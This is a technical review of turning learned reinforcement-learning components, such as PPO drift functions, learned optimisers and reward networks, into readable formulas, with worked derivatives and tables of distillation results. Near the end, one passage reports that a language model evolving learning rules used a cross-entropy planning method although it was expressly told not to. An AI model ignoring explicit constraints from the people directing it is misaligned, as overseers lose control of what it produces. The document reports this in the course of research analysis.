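A language model's training data may already contain the equation it is asked to find. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) points out that older benchmarks rely on famous physics equations, which probably appear in that data. A newer benchmark, LLM-SRBench, has 239 problems that rewrite known equations or combine terms in new ways.

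These systems have been tried on scientific equations, but apparently no one has published a case of using them to distil a reward or loss network. There are few examples even without language models. The loss network that Goldie and colleagues distilled seems to be the only one distilled in reinforcement learning, and no one seems to have published a symbolic regression of a reward network found by an outer search. Some researchers search for formulas directly, without a teacher network, as *Searching the Space of Feed-Forward Neural-Network Weight-Update Rules* (2026) does for rules that change a network's weights. This can produce a readable rule, but it cannot explain an existing network.

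Language models could help with distillation because they would tend to suggest formulas that people can read. This tendency is also a risk, because a model given variables named "advantage" and "probability ratio" is likely to propose a textbook loss, which may fit well enough to be accepted. Repeating the search with the variables renamed x₁ and x₂ would show how much the names influenced the formula.

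## Writing a formula by hand from plots

When a network's output depends on only two quantities, a person can plot the whole function and write a formula for its shape without symbolic regression. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (Lu, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) did this with a loss network. The paper calls the learning rule that uses the network Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO), and the version that uses the handwritten formula Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO).

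### PPO's clipping as a penalty

Both rules are variants of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that collects a batch of experience and then takes several gradient steps on it. After the first step, the policy is no longer the one that collected the data. PPO keeps track of the difference with the probability ratio

r = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

If an action had probability 0.2 when the learner took it and has 0.3 now, r is 1.5. A learner could simply maximise the average of rA, where A is the advantage, but *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) warns that this leads to excessively large updates. PPO maximises the average of

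min(rA, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)

instead, where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2 and A = 1, the objective rises with r up to 1.2 and is flat from there on, so the learner gains nothing by making the action still more probable. With A = −1, it gains nothing by lowering r below 0.8. The minimum makes the clipping one-sided. If a bad action has become more probable, the learner still gets the full push to correct it.

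Clipping removes a sample's own gradient, but its ratio can still move because all the samples share the same weights. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2019) reports ratios above 4 on almost all its benchmark tasks. In 25% to 45% of cases, depending on the task, the rest of the batch was moving a clipped ratio further outside the clipping range. The paper's remedy, called rollback, reverses a sample's gradient when its ratio is outside that range.

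PPO's objective can also be written as rA minus a penalty, as Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, showed:

objective = rA − f(r, A), with f_PPO = max(0, [r − clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)]A)

At r = 1.5 and A = 1 this gives 1.5 − 0.3 = 1.2, the same as before. The penalty f is the drift function from the previous section. It must be nonnegative everywhere, and its value and slope must both be zero at r = 1. Kuba and colleagues proved that any rule of this form improves the policy at every update and converges to an optimal one. The proof depends on the zero slope, because it prevents the penalty from cancelling the first small step towards a better policy, so learning can only stop where no better policy exists.

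The theorem assumes that the learner maximises the objective exactly, whereas real learners take a few gradient steps on samples. It also covers every valid drift, including f = 0, so it doesn't help in choosing between them. Lu and colleagues left that choice to an outer search.

### Building the conditions into the network

They gave the network eight inputs: 1 − r, (1 − r)², log r, (log r)², and each of these multiplied by A. All eight are zero at r = 1. A network without bias terms (constants added inside each layer) outputs zero when its inputs are all zero, so its output N is zero there too. The drift is

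f = ReLU(N − 10⁻⁶ + f_PPO)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. This makes f nonnegative. At r = 1 the expression in brackets is −10⁻⁶, which ReLU turns into zero, and it stays below zero for very small changes in r, so the slope at r = 1 is zero as well. Every network that the search could produce was therefore a valid drift.

Adding f_PPO started the search close to PPO, so it only had to find a correction. If PPO's drift had been the best possible, the network could have learned to output zero.

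The search used evolution strategies, with the learner's return at the end of training as the fitness. It ran for 672 generations of 32 candidates, or about 21,500 learners, each trained for 30 million steps on the simulated robot Ant. This took two days on four graphics processors. Lu and colleagues also ran the search on other robots and found that the resulting drifts generally had similar characteristics. They chose the drift from Ant for the main analysis.

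### Reading the heat map

Lu and colleagues plotted the derivative of the objective with respect to r as a heat map, with r on the horizontal axis and A on the vertical axis. A gradient step makes the action more probable where the derivative is positive.

The lines r = 1 and A = 0 divide the map into quadrants. In the upper left, a good action has become less probable, and in the lower right, a bad one has become more probable. PPO corrects both at full strength. In the other two quadrants, a good action has become more probable or a bad one less probable, so the only question is how far the policy should move. Both features that Lu and colleagues named are in those two quadrants.

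In the lower left, where a bad action has become less probable, PPO's derivative drops to zero at r = 1 − ε. The network's derivative becomes positive in a large region roughly below that point, which makes the bad action more probable again. Lu and colleagues recognised this as rollback and think it stops the learner from abandoning actions that only look poor at the moment.

In the upper right, where a good action has become more probable, PPO's derivative drops to zero at r = 1 + ε. The network's derivative still pushes the action's probability up, but less and less, and hardly at all when the advantage is extreme. Lu and colleagues call this cautious optimism, and suggest that extreme advantages may come from errors in the learner's value estimates.

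They also inferred from the two features together that LPO should produce policies with higher entropy, because a learner that neither abandons bad actions nor rushes towards the most promising ones should spread its probability more evenly. In training on Ant over 10 random seeds, policy entropy was clearly higher with LPO than with PPO. This supports their reading of the map, because the map contains no information about entropy.

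### The two-line formula

The formula for the drift has one line for each sign of the advantage:

f = ReLU((r − 1)A − α tanh((r − 1)A/α)) if A ≥ 0

f = ReLU(log(r)A − β tanh(log(r)A/β)) if A < 0

with α = 2 and β = 0.6. Since x − α tanh(x/α) has the same sign as x, ReLU sets the drift to zero whenever the policy has moved against the advantage. In the other two quadrants, tanh(x/α) is close to x/α for small changes, so the two terms nearly cancel and the penalty is tiny. For large changes tanh levels off and the penalty grows.

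Differentiating gives the slopes that the learner follows. Where the penalty is active, the derivative of the objective is

A[1 − tanh²((r − 1)A/α)] if A ≥ 0

A − (A/r) tanh²(log(r)A/β) if A < 0

For a bad action with A = −1 whose probability has halved (r = 0.5), log(r)A is 0.693, and dividing by 0.6 gives 1.155. The square of its tanh is 0.672, so the derivative is −1 + 0.672/0.5 ≈ +0.34. For a good action with A = 1 and r = 1.5, the derivative is 1 − tanh²(0.25) ≈ 0.94. PPO's derivative with ε = 0.2 is zero in both cases.

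| r | A | PPO | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −1 | 0 | −0.59 |
| 0.5 | −1 | 0 | +0.34 |
| 0.3 | −1 | 0 | +2.10 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.42 |

The formula's derivative can also be smaller for an extreme advantage than for a moderate one. At r = 2, it is 0.79 for an advantage of 1 and 0.28 for an advantage of 4. Lu and colleagues had seen the network's curves for different advantages cross in this way, and they note that the formula reproduces the crossing.

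A written formula also allows checks that are hard to do by eye. For A = −1, its derivative changes sign at r ≈ 0.56. The learner lowers the action's probability above that ratio and raises it below, so within one batch the sample's own gradient moves r towards 0.56. The next batch starts again from r = 1, so the probability can keep falling. The balance point is about 0.41 for A = −0.5 and 0.70 for A = −2, so the more negative the advantage, the less the action's probability falls in one batch. Lu and colleagues describe the network as holding r near 1 − ε. If ε is 0.2, the formula does that only when A is about −4, which is rare because the code rescales advantages to a standard deviation of 1 in each batch. The formula reproduces the network's rollback, but for ordinary advantages its rollback seems to start at a lower ratio than the network's.

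### What the training results support

Lu and colleagues trained learners with PPO, LPO and DPO on eight tasks in Brax, a fast physics simulator, with 10 random seeds each. The search for the drift had used only one of these tasks. LPO and DPO both beat PPO on most of the tasks and varied less between runs, and DPO matched LPO. Neither was tuned separately. Both used the settings chosen for PPO, which differ from task to task, for example in the number of passes over each batch. They also compared the three rules on four MinAtar games, again with 10 seeds and settings tuned for PPO. These games are a harder test of transfer because they have discrete actions and no robot-like joints.

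These experiments show training fidelity, since learners with the formula (DPO) reached about the same returns as learners with the network (LPO). This match is the strongest evidence on tasks where LPO clearly beat PPO, the baseline. Entropy was also well above PPO's with both DPO and LPO.

Lu and colleagues compared the two heat maps by eye and reported no R² or other measure of the distance between the derivatives, so they didn't show output fidelity. They also chose the formula partly for how well it trained, leaving out a further feature of the network after trying it and finding that it didn't help. This makes the formula weaker evidence about its teacher, as retraining the constants did for Zheng and colleagues' formula.

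The results also do not separate the effects of the two features. One could test each by training some learners with the formula's first line for positive advantages and PPO's drift for negative ones, and others with PPO's drift for positive advantages and the formula's second line for negative ones. Both combinations are valid drifts, and a Brax learner trains within minutes.

### The spikes near r = 1

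Lu and colleagues left one feature out of the formula, a set of spikes in the derivative around r = 1, in the upper left and lower right quadrants. The spikes appeared consistently in LPO's networks, but adding them to the formula did not improve performance, so Lu and colleagues speculate that the spikes are mostly artifacts of how the network was parameterised.

The architecture makes this plausible. Subtracting 10⁻⁶ guarantees that the drift is flat at r = 1, as the theory requires, but if N rises with a slope of 1, the flat stretch ends a millionth away, and the drift can be steep from there. One of the network's inputs is (1 − r)A, which is positive in just those two quadrants, so a positive weight on it would produce steep slopes there and nowhere else near r = 1. This term could also be useful, because it would strengthen the correction when an action's probability has just moved the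 wrong way, and ratios near 1 are common because every batch starts there.

The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. DPO matched LPO, so there may have been little left to gain from the spikes even if they help the network. A better test would be to remove the spikes from the network by replacing its drift with a smooth curve in those two quadrants for ratios between, say, 0.95 and 1.05, and then to train new learners. If they did as well as learners trained with the original network, the spikes would be unnecessary.

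That still wouldn't show where the spikes come from, since a feature can be useless for some reason other than the parameterisation. Their consistency doesn't settle the question either, because the networks that have them share an architecture. Lu and colleagues searched for one drift from scratch, without PPO inside it, and this version, LPO-Zero, had no spikes. But it also used a wider network with a different activation function, was trained on several robots at once, and performed much worse than LPO. Any of these differences could explain the missing spikes. Lu and colleagues also repeated the search with different sets of inputs, for 208 generations instead of 672, and several of these sets produced drifts that performed well. If heat maps of those networks showed the spikes moving or vanishing with the inputs while performance stayed the same, the spikes would be artifacts.

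This matters little to an engineer who wants a better PPO, but anyone who wants to know what the network computes should treat the spikes as part of that computation until someone has done the test.

### Overfitting to the code

Lu and colleagues warn that their approach could overfit to details of the implementation. They built LPO on Brax's version of PPO, which is designed more for short running times than for learning from little data. Testing on new robots doesn't address this concern if the code stays the same.

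One such detail that could affect the formula is the rescaling of advantages, which Lu and colleagues added to Brax's code because it improved PPO on most tasks. The formula's constants, 2 and 0.6, are in the rescaled units. In code without rescaling, a good action might have an advantage of 100, and at r = 1.1 the formula's derivative would then be about 0.02, where PPO's would be 100. Learning from that action would practically stop once its probability had risen by 10%. If advantages were around 0.01, tanh would stay near zero and the formula would hardly limit the policy at all. PPO's clipping has neither problem, because its limits apply to r alone.

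The number of gradient steps per batch also matters. Every valid drift has zero slope at r = 1, so LPO, DPO and PPO are the same algorithm when each batch gets a single step. With more steps, the ratios spread further from 1 and the drift's shape matters more. The search on Ant made four passes over each batch, split into 32 minibatches. The Brax tests varied the number of passes, so they partly test whether the results depend on this setting.

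Goldie and colleagues later retrained LPO networks in different code, once on Ant and once on MinAtar, and distilled them automatically. They also asked a language model to improve PPO's drift directly. The drifts it wrote stayed close to PPO and did worse than the learned networks on the training environments but better on unfamiliar ones. This is limited evidence, with only one search per setting, but it suggests that learned drifts can fit their training environment too closely, regardless of any effect from the code.

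### A drift that changes during training

LPO's drift stays the same throughout training. Jackson, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, made it depend on training progress. They added a second copy of the network's eight inputs, each multiplied by n/N, where n is the number of steps taken so far and N is the total. The new inputs are also zero at r = 1, so the network still satisfies the conditions on a drift. They ran the search on a single MinAtar game, Space Invaders.

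Their heat maps for the start, middle and end of training show the drift reversing. At the start, it has rollback for bad actions and no clipping for good ones, which Jackson and colleagues consider close to the original analysis of LPO. At the end, it has rollback for good actions and no clipping for bad ones. Early in training, the average push on sampled actions raises their probability, which keeps entropy high while learners explore. Later it lowers their probability, and learners settle. Over three seeds, the time-aware rule did significantly better than LPO and PPO on a wide range of MinAtar and Brax tasks, though it often overtook PPO only towards the end of training.

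The early heat map is some reassurance about overfitting, because rollback reappeared after a search on a very different environment. The late one shows the limits of a formula in r and A. At r = 1.5 and A = 1, DPO's derivative is 0.94 at every point in training. No choice of α and β can make it positive early on and negative later, so a formula for the time-aware network needs n/N as a third variable. A simple candidate is

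f = (1 − n/N) f_early + (n/N) f_late

where f_early could be DPO's drift and f_late a drift with the rollback on the other side. A weighted average of two valid drifts is itself valid, and the heat map from the middle of training would show whether the change really is this gradual.

On this account, DPO describes LPO reasonably well, since LPO's network had no access to time either. But DPO doesn't show that optimism suits learners in general. The search found the best drift it could that stayed the same throughout training. When the drift was allowed to vary, the search kept the optimism only for the early part of training.

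The better results could come from the schedule or from the extra freedom that the added inputs give the network. One could separate these effects by holding n/N at 0 in the finished network and training new learners.

### Why this case was favourable

The network had eight inputs but only two underlying quantities, so one heat map showed the entire function over the plotted range. Adding one extra variable, n/N, required a series of maps. The reward networks in the rebuilt Ackley and Littman world have 28 inputs, which make 378 pairs, and a map of any one pair would change with the values of the other 26 inputs.

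Theory had also determined most of the formula in advance. Lu and colleagues knew that the objective was rA minus a penalty. They also knew where the penalty had to be zero and that it could never be negative. They only had to describe its shape in two quadrants, with PPO as a reference. Nobody has a comparable theory of what an evolved reward should look like. Relying on PPO also had a drawback, because a search that starts at PPO is likely to end near it. LPO-Zero, which started from scratch, learned to clip only for negative advantages, and Lu and colleagues did not base a formula on it.

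Unlike a reward network, the network never received an observation. A ratio of 1.5 means the same thing for a walking robot as for Space Invaders, and rescaling gives the advantages a common unit. A formula read from one robot's network could therefore be tried on a video game unchanged.

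## How often extracted formulas have held up

Few researchers have turned a learned network of this kind into a formula and then tested the formula. Most of them distilled a network from a single outer search, so a good result may reflect one network that happened to be simple. The published cases probably also lean towards successes, because researchers have little reason to write up a useless formula. Goldie and colleagues, by contrast, tried several methods on several teachers and reported what failed.

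The table below lists the attempts, including those from earlier sections. It includes learned optimisers because there are so few cases with loss networks. It also includes an undated manuscript, *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, although its formulas come from recorded rewards and human labels, not from a network that an outer search produced. The manuscript is useful because the correct reward was known, so one can count how often the formula search found it.

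| Source | Teacher | Inputs | Method | Fidelity tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Optimiser with raw gradients | 1, over 20 steps | Symbolic regression | Output, training | R² about 0.5; final loss rose from 0.19 to 0.33 |
| Zheng and colleagues | Best optimiser, with processed gradients | 3, over 20 steps | Symbolic regression | Output, training | R² 0.88; final loss rose from 0.08 to 0.09 |
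| Lu and colleagues | Drift function | 2 quantities | By hand | Training | Matched the teacher |
| Goldie and colleagues | Drift function (two networks) | 2 quantities | Symbolic regression | Training | Matched both teachers |
| Goldie and colleagues | Simple optimiser (two networks) | 8 | Symbolic regression | Training | Poor; one gave invalid values in new environments |
| Goldie and colleagues | Larger optimiser (two networks) | 20 | Symbolic regression | Training | Near-constant formulas that failed |
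| Goldie and colleagues | Two recurrent networks | 19 and 20, plus memory | Not attempted | – | – |
| *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* | Recorded rewards from navigation tasks | Positions of agent and goal | AI Feynman | Recovery of the true reward, training | 2 of 4 recovered |
| Same | Small sets of human labels | Positions of object and goal | AI Feynman | Same | 1 of 3 recovered |
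| Same | Larger sets of human labels | Positions of object and goal | AI Feynman | Same | 2 of 3 recovered |

### The broadest comparison

Goldie and colleagues distilled three kinds of network without memory: the drift function of Learned Policy Optimisation, a simple optimiser, and a larger optimiser called OPEN. The simple optimiser computes the change to each of a learner's weights from eight numbers, which are the weight, its gradient and six running averages of past gradients. OPEN's inputs also describe how far training has progressed, how deep in the learner's network the weight lies and how inactive the neighbouring neuron is. OPEN takes the gradient and each average as a size and a sign, and its 20 inputs include a random number.

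Evolution strategies produced six teacher networks, two of each kind, with one trained on the simulated robot Ant and the other on four MinAtar games. PySR then searched for formulas on synthetic inputs, using 31 populations and up to 40 nodes per formula for the drift functions. The optimisers were harder to distil and got a larger search, with 160 populations and up to 60 nodes per formula.

To test a formula, Goldie and colleagues trained new learners with it in ten environments: the four games, four robots, a pole-balancing task and Craftax-Classic, a survival game. They used 16 random seeds per environment and averaged the middle half of the scores to limit the influence of unusual runs. Comparing seeds reveals how much learners vary under one formula, but not whether a second outer search would have produced a network that is equally easy to distil, because each teacher came from a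 single search.

As a control, Goldie and colleagues also trained ordinary neural networks to copy each teacher from the same kind of synthetic inputs. If a network copy works and a formula doesn't, the inputs contained enough information, so the problem is either the search for a formula or the limit on its length.

For the drift functions, the formulas and the copies all did about as well as their teachers, and often slightly better in new environments.

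The evidence from the simple optimiser was mixed. On Ant, the teacher hardly learned, so the formula had nothing useful to copy. On MinAtar, the formula did poorly in the games the teacher was trained on and produced invalid numbers in new environments. Goldie and colleagues think that even eight inputs make the search for a formula difficult.

With OPEN, the search produced two nearly constant formulas, and learners failed with both. The formula from MinAtar also produced invalid numbers in new environments. But copies the same size as the teacher rarely lost performance and sometimes generalised slightly better, which suggests the synthetic inputs were adequate.

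So two of the six formulas worked, or two of five if one leaves out the teacher that could not learn.

Goldie and colleagues ruled out formulas for networks with a memory because they have too many variables. They trained neural networks to copy them instead, and the results give some idea of what a formula might have achieved. The Learned Policy Gradient processes only 20 steps at a time, and its copies did slightly better than the original in new environments. A recurrent version of OPEN carries its memory through a whole training run, which can last tens of thousands of steps. Its copies learned from sequences of only 20 or 100 steps and did poorly, so the number of variables was not the only obstacle to distilling it into a formula.

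### Can a person read the distilled programs?

Goldie and colleagues printed their programs in an appendix. Written as mathematics, with rounded constants, the drift formula from MinAtar is

f = max(N, −0.86)

N = [max(min(0.15, −0.97(r − 1)), min(−0.28 − log r, A²)) · tanh|A − 0.46|]² + tanh[(r − 1)A / max(1.32², A − log r)]

where r is again the probability ratio and A the advantage. Hardly anyone could say from this what the formula does to a learner. But most of the clutter only decides which piece applies where, so a reader can choose the range that matters and drop the rest. For r between 0.85 and 2 and A between −1.5 and 1.5, the formula reduces to

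f ≈ 0.94(r − 1)² tanh²(A − 0.46) + tanh(0.57(r − 1)A)

The second term produces the nonzero slope at r = 1 noted earlier, about 0.57A, so the learner follows a slope of about 0.43A instead of A. In other words, the formula weakens the push on each action by more than half, from the first small change onwards. (If the code replaces negative drifts with zero, as the teacher does, the push weakens only after the policy has moved in the direction the advantage favours.)

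On this reading, it is unclear why such a formula trains learners well, since a valid drift has no slope at r = 1. Part of the reason may be that the learners used an Adam-type optimiser, which divides each gradient by its recent size, so shrinking all gradients by the same factor changes little. Repeating the test with plain gradient descent would show whether the formula's success depends on the optimiser. Either way, learners can do as well with a formula as with its teacher, even when the formula breaks a rule that the designers built the teacher to obey.

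The optimiser formulas are much shorter after simplification, and reading them shows why they failed. OPEN's formula from Ant is

update = −0.00041 − 0.00014cε

where ε is the random number and c is between 0.76 and 1, depending on one running average. The gradient doesn't appear at all. This formula moves every weight by nearly the same amount, with some noise, whatever the learner has experienced.

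The simple optimiser's formula from MinAtar looks more sensible:

update ≈ max(0, 0.00037(4.07 + 0.54g + m₁ + m₂ + m₃ + m₄))

Here g is the gradient and the m's are four running averages. Apart from the constant, this is gradient descent with momentum. But the update can never be negative, so a weight could move in only one direction. The other three optimiser formulas have the same defect, since apart from the noise their output never changes sign. If the surrounding code subtracts the average update over all weights, the constant cancels and the formula becomes a plausible optimiser. If it doesn't, the weights drift steadily, which could eventually produce invalid numbers. Readers can't tell from the formula alone whether the code does this subtraction, so an extracted formula should come with the code that uses its output.

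Goldie and colleagues rated the interpretability of their distilled programs as medium, because the many constants obscure what the programs do. That seems fair for the drift functions. The optimiser formulas are easy to read, but the search that produced them failed, so they don't describe the teacher.

### Counting recovered rewards

*Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* used AI Feynman to find a reward formula from examples of states, actions and rewards. A person then chose among the three most accurate formulas.

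The four navigation tasks had two kinds of reward. In two of them, the reward was minus the distance to the goal, and AI Feynman found it exactly. In the other two it was exp(−distance), and AI Feynman returned something else. For a point moving through a large maze, the formula was

r = 0.1 exp(cos Δx + cos Δy)

where Δx and Δy are the agent's offsets from the goal. On a million random inputs most of the errors were small, and agents trained on this reward did about as well in the end as agents trained on the true one, with less variation between runs. The manuscript suggests that the formula's gentler slope guides agents that are still far from the goal.

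A cosine repeats, though, which matters in a large enough world:

| Offset from goal (Δx, with Δy = 0) | True reward | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 6.28 | 0.002 | 0.74 |

The formula gives the same reward at an offset of 6.28 as at the goal. An agent in a maze that extends this far could settle at a false goal, and an average error over random inputs might barely reflect the problem. An auditor with the formula can find every such point without running an agent.

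Four people provided the human labels by watching recordings of a robot arm and sketching how well it was doing. They labelled fewer than a tenth of the states in a typical recording, and the software filled in the rest by drawing straight lines between labels. The arm's three tasks were reaching a point, pushing a block and sliding a puck. In each task, the environment's own reward was the negative of the distance to the target.

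AI Feynman recovered the distance only for sliding when given 1,000 to 2,500 labelled steps from near the end of training. When given 3,000 to 10,000 steps, including noisier ones from somewhat earlier, it recovered the distance for reaching and pushing but not for sliding. It succeeded once and failed once on each of these tasks, so the choice of data seems to have mattered more than the task. Overall, it succeeded in five of ten attempts.

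One failed formula also shows how easily people read too much into an equation. For sliding, the larger data set gave

r = −23[(Δx + Δz)Δy]²

The puck and the target both lie on the table, so Δz is about zero and the reward is −23(ΔxΔy)². This treats the two horizontal directions identically, although the manuscript takes the separate factor Δy as a sign that the labellers cared most about closeness in the y direction. The formula also gives the highest possible reward, 0, whenever either offset is zero. A puck half a metre from the target along one axis therefore gets the same reward as a puck on the target, which the labellers are unlikely to have meant.

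A formula could train agents well without recovering the true reward. The pushing formula from the smaller set contains the term sin(1/cos(…)), which has no obvious meaning, but agents trained on it pushed the block closer to the target than agents trained on the true distance.

These results probably understate what one can do with a network, because human labels are noisy and people struggle to label bad behaviour. When the data included everything from the start of training, neither AI Feynman nor a neural network learned anything useful, partly because people had given constant labels to over 20% of the steps in the first quarter. A reward network can supply an exact output for any input with very little compute. However, the human labels approximated a short formula, and an evolved reward may not have one.

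### Success rates when a formula exists

Symbolic regression benchmarks show roughly how often a search finds the correct formula when one exists. The best-known benchmark, SRBench, includes 116 equations from Feynman's physics lectures and 14 describing systems that change over time. *Vitrify Exact Learning* (2026) introduces a method that, on noise-free data, recovered 74.1% of the physics equations and all 14 of the others.

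The scoring was too strict for some of these equations. On 20 of the physics problems, the returned formula matched the test data to within a billionth, but the software failed to match it to the right equation. In 16 of those cases, the formula contained a square root and the software could not rearrange it into the expected form. If numerical matches count as correct, the success rate is 90.8%. This matters for rewards that use distances, because distance formulas contain square roots. When a method is tested on known rewards, comparing values as well as symbols would catch these matches.

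In another respect, the scoring is too lenient for rewards. It accepts a formula that differs from the true one by a constant factor. *ERBench* (Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues, 2026) defines recovery the same way, allowing any nonzero factor. A factor of −1 would therefore pass, even though an agent trained on that reward would seek out the worst outcomes.

In *Call for Action*, Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) ran 25 methods 30 times each on the 24 data sets in the newest version of SRBench. No method was best on all of them. The study scored predictions with R² and doesn't give a recovery rate for comparison.

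The recovery rate for distilled networks will probably be lower than 74%. Kahlmeyer and colleagues point out that the physics equations have been public for years and that developers can tune their methods to them. They also show that recovery falls as equations get longer, for every method they know of. In one of their tests, PySR recovered between 96.5% and 100% of 40 physics equations, depending on the amount of data, but those equations were simple enough that another method found all of them by trying formulas in order of size. The most important reason to expect a lower rate is that every benchmark problem is built from a formula, while a teacher network with thousands of weights may not match any short formula.

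Even when the true formula is unknown, one can measure whether repeated searches agree. Kahlmeyer and colleagues score partial success by the share of distinct subexpressions that two formulas have in common. For example, (x + y) × z and (x + y) + z share four of their six distinct subexpressions. Comparing formulas from several searches on one teacher in the same way would show which parts recur and which appear only once.

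### Searching for a formula without a teacher

The outer search can instead work on formulas from the start. Learners then train on the same formula that people read, so it does not have to approximate a network. In *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* (2010), Niekum, Barto and Spector evolved reward programs that helped agents learn better than the task's own reward did. In *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues evolved small expression trees that turn observations into a reward. For losses in supervised learning, EvoMAL (2022) uses evolution to find the form of the loss and gradient descent to tune its constants.

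This approach takes a lot of computation because learners have to be trained with every candidate function, so Goldie and colleagues left it out of their experiments. An earlier search, which produced the optimiser Lion, evaluated 30,000 candidate functions in a single run, even though it started from human-designed optimisers. In reinforcement learning, each evaluation also needs a simulated environment.

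Because language models propose better candidates, testing tens or hundreds can be enough. The survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes Eureka, in which a language model writes a reward program, reads a summary of the training results and revises the program. Eureka's rewards did better than those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra have the model write the observations together with the reward, so the search also produces the reward's variables.

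A program in plain code allows quick checks. Among the drifts that a language model wrote for Goldie and colleagues, the one for MinAtar is

f = max(0, A[x²/2 − log(1 + x²/2)]), with x = log(r)/ε

The bracket is never negative, so when the advantage A is negative, the product is never positive and the drift is always zero. The rule therefore doesn't limit how far a learner may move away from an action that turned out badly. The language model's comments in the code don't mention this, but it is easy to verify.

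Reading the winning program can also reveal a poor search, which the score alone cannot distinguish from a hard task. In *RLDISCOVER*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite up to five parts of working reinforcement-learning programs, and improved all 26 combinations of task and algorithm that they tried. The gain for Ant was only 1.4%. The winning program for Ant still used the ordinary squared error in one of its losses, whereas almost every other winner had replaced it with a version less sensitive to large errors. Li and colleagues concluded that the search had explored too little. When they started again from stronger code, they gained 27.3%.

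A readable program can still work well on only a few tasks. Li and colleagues tested four winning programs on eight tasks that were not used to evolve them. Three programs improved results on six or seven of the tasks, but the fourth did so on only two. The fourth program changes its behaviour after fixed numbers of training steps, which may suit some tasks but not others. The better programs measure progress as a fraction of total training steps, as the time-aware drift in the previous section does. Someone who reads "after 200,000 steps" in a program can suspect this problem before running a test.

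A learning rule written as code can still be hard to understand as a whole. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, evolved complete learning rules and forbade the usual ingredients, such as value estimates that build on later ones. One of the two best rules learns a model of the environment, predicts rewards and episode endings, plans several steps ahead and trains the policy to imitate the plan. It also has separate loss terms for smoothness, diversity and several other properties. Each line is readable, but working out which terms matter would take experiments much like those for a network.

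Anyone reading the code can see at once that that rule also uses a cross-entropy method for planning, even though the language model was expressly told not to use one.

On ten environments, five of them new, the same rule beat every standard algorithm in two, tied with the best in two and did worse than the best in six. It scored 248 on Swimmer, where the best standard algorithm scored 95, but 1,604 on the walking robot Walker2d, where the best scored 4,595. Sygkounas and colleagues describe their rules as new combinations of existing mechanisms.

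Scores from such searches can be very uncertain. One of Li and colleagues' programs, evolved for a robot arm that picks up and places an object, earned returns of 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 from three random seeds, so its average of about 965 is far from the result of any single run.

Direct search suits an engineer who wants a good, readable rule, but it may find a different solution from an existing network's. Goldie and colleagues suggest that direct search and distillation can work together if a language model starts from a distilled formula and improves it. The improved formula would need its own description, since each change may take it further from the original network.

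### What predicts success

In Goldie and colleagues' experiments, distillation became less successful as the number of inputs rose from two to eight and then 20. But the drift function also had a largely known form, which evolved rewards lack. Adding irrelevant inputs to a drift function and distilling it again could separate the effect of the number of inputs from the effect of having a known form.

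The number of variables alone can give a misleading idea of how hard a formula is to find. Zheng and colleagues' best optimiser has 60 variables, from three inputs over 20 steps, yet the search found a good formula for it. That formula treats every variable in the same way and adds up the results, so it has far fewer than 60 parts to discover. How the inputs combine probably matters more than how many there are, and AI Feynman's tests for sums and products can check how they combine before anyone runs a long search.

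Memory makes distillation harder, and its length matters. Zheng and colleagues succeeded with a window of 20 steps, but no one has yet succeeded with a memory that lasts a whole training run.

The range of the samples affects both the search and the test of its result. Kahlmeyer and colleagues sampled the function exp(x) − x³ on shifted intervals and found that the success of two search methods changed with the interval. They also note that x² and x² + log x are almost indistinguishable for large x when the data contain slight noise. A teacher's outputs have no measurement noise, but a formula limited to 40 nodes always leaves some error, which can hide a small term just as easily. Running the search on several ranges is therefore worthwhile.

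## Checking whether a formula depends on the observation format

A formula can fit its network closely and still describe little more than the observation format, which is how one environment presents its state. The format includes the pixels or coordinates, their scaling and timing, and display elements such as a score counter. A format artifact is a feature of a formula that changes or disappears when the network receives the same situations in a different format.

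Villar and Hogg (2023) observe in *Towards fully covariant machine learning* that any representation of data involves arbitrary choices by the investigator. Choosing feet over metres does not affect the process that produced the data, so it should not change a conclusion about that process. A coefficient of 2 per metre does become 0.61 per foot, so formulas from two formats need to be converted to the same variables before they are compared.

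### Extraction errors and encoding dependence

Suppose a formula for a game's reward network contains the brightness of the top row of pixels. This could be an extraction error, where the network's output doesn't depend on that row and the formula is wrong to include it. It could also be encoding dependence, where the network does compute its reward from that row because the game prints the score there. More data or a longer search can remove an extraction error but not encoding dependence, because even a perfect formula would reproduce it.

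In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) isolated extraction errors by comparing attributions from two networks. They trained the first to classify handwritten digits from pixels between 0 and 1. They then built the second for pixels between −1 and 0, using the same weights and changing only the constants in the first layer to cancel the shift. Both networks gave the same output for every image, so any difference between their attributions had to come from the attribution method.

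The same thing happens with one input. Suppose R = 2x + 1 and a bright pixel is coded as x = 1. With the new code z = x − 1, the same function is R = 2z + 3 and the same pixel is z = 0.

| Attribution | Pixel coded as 1 | Same pixel coded as 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline zero | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, baseline black | 2 | 2 |

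Kindermans and colleagues found this pattern in their digit networks, but a black baseline didn't always help. When they added a fixed chequered box to every image and again cancelled it inside the network, the box appeared in the integrated-gradient maps for every baseline they tried.

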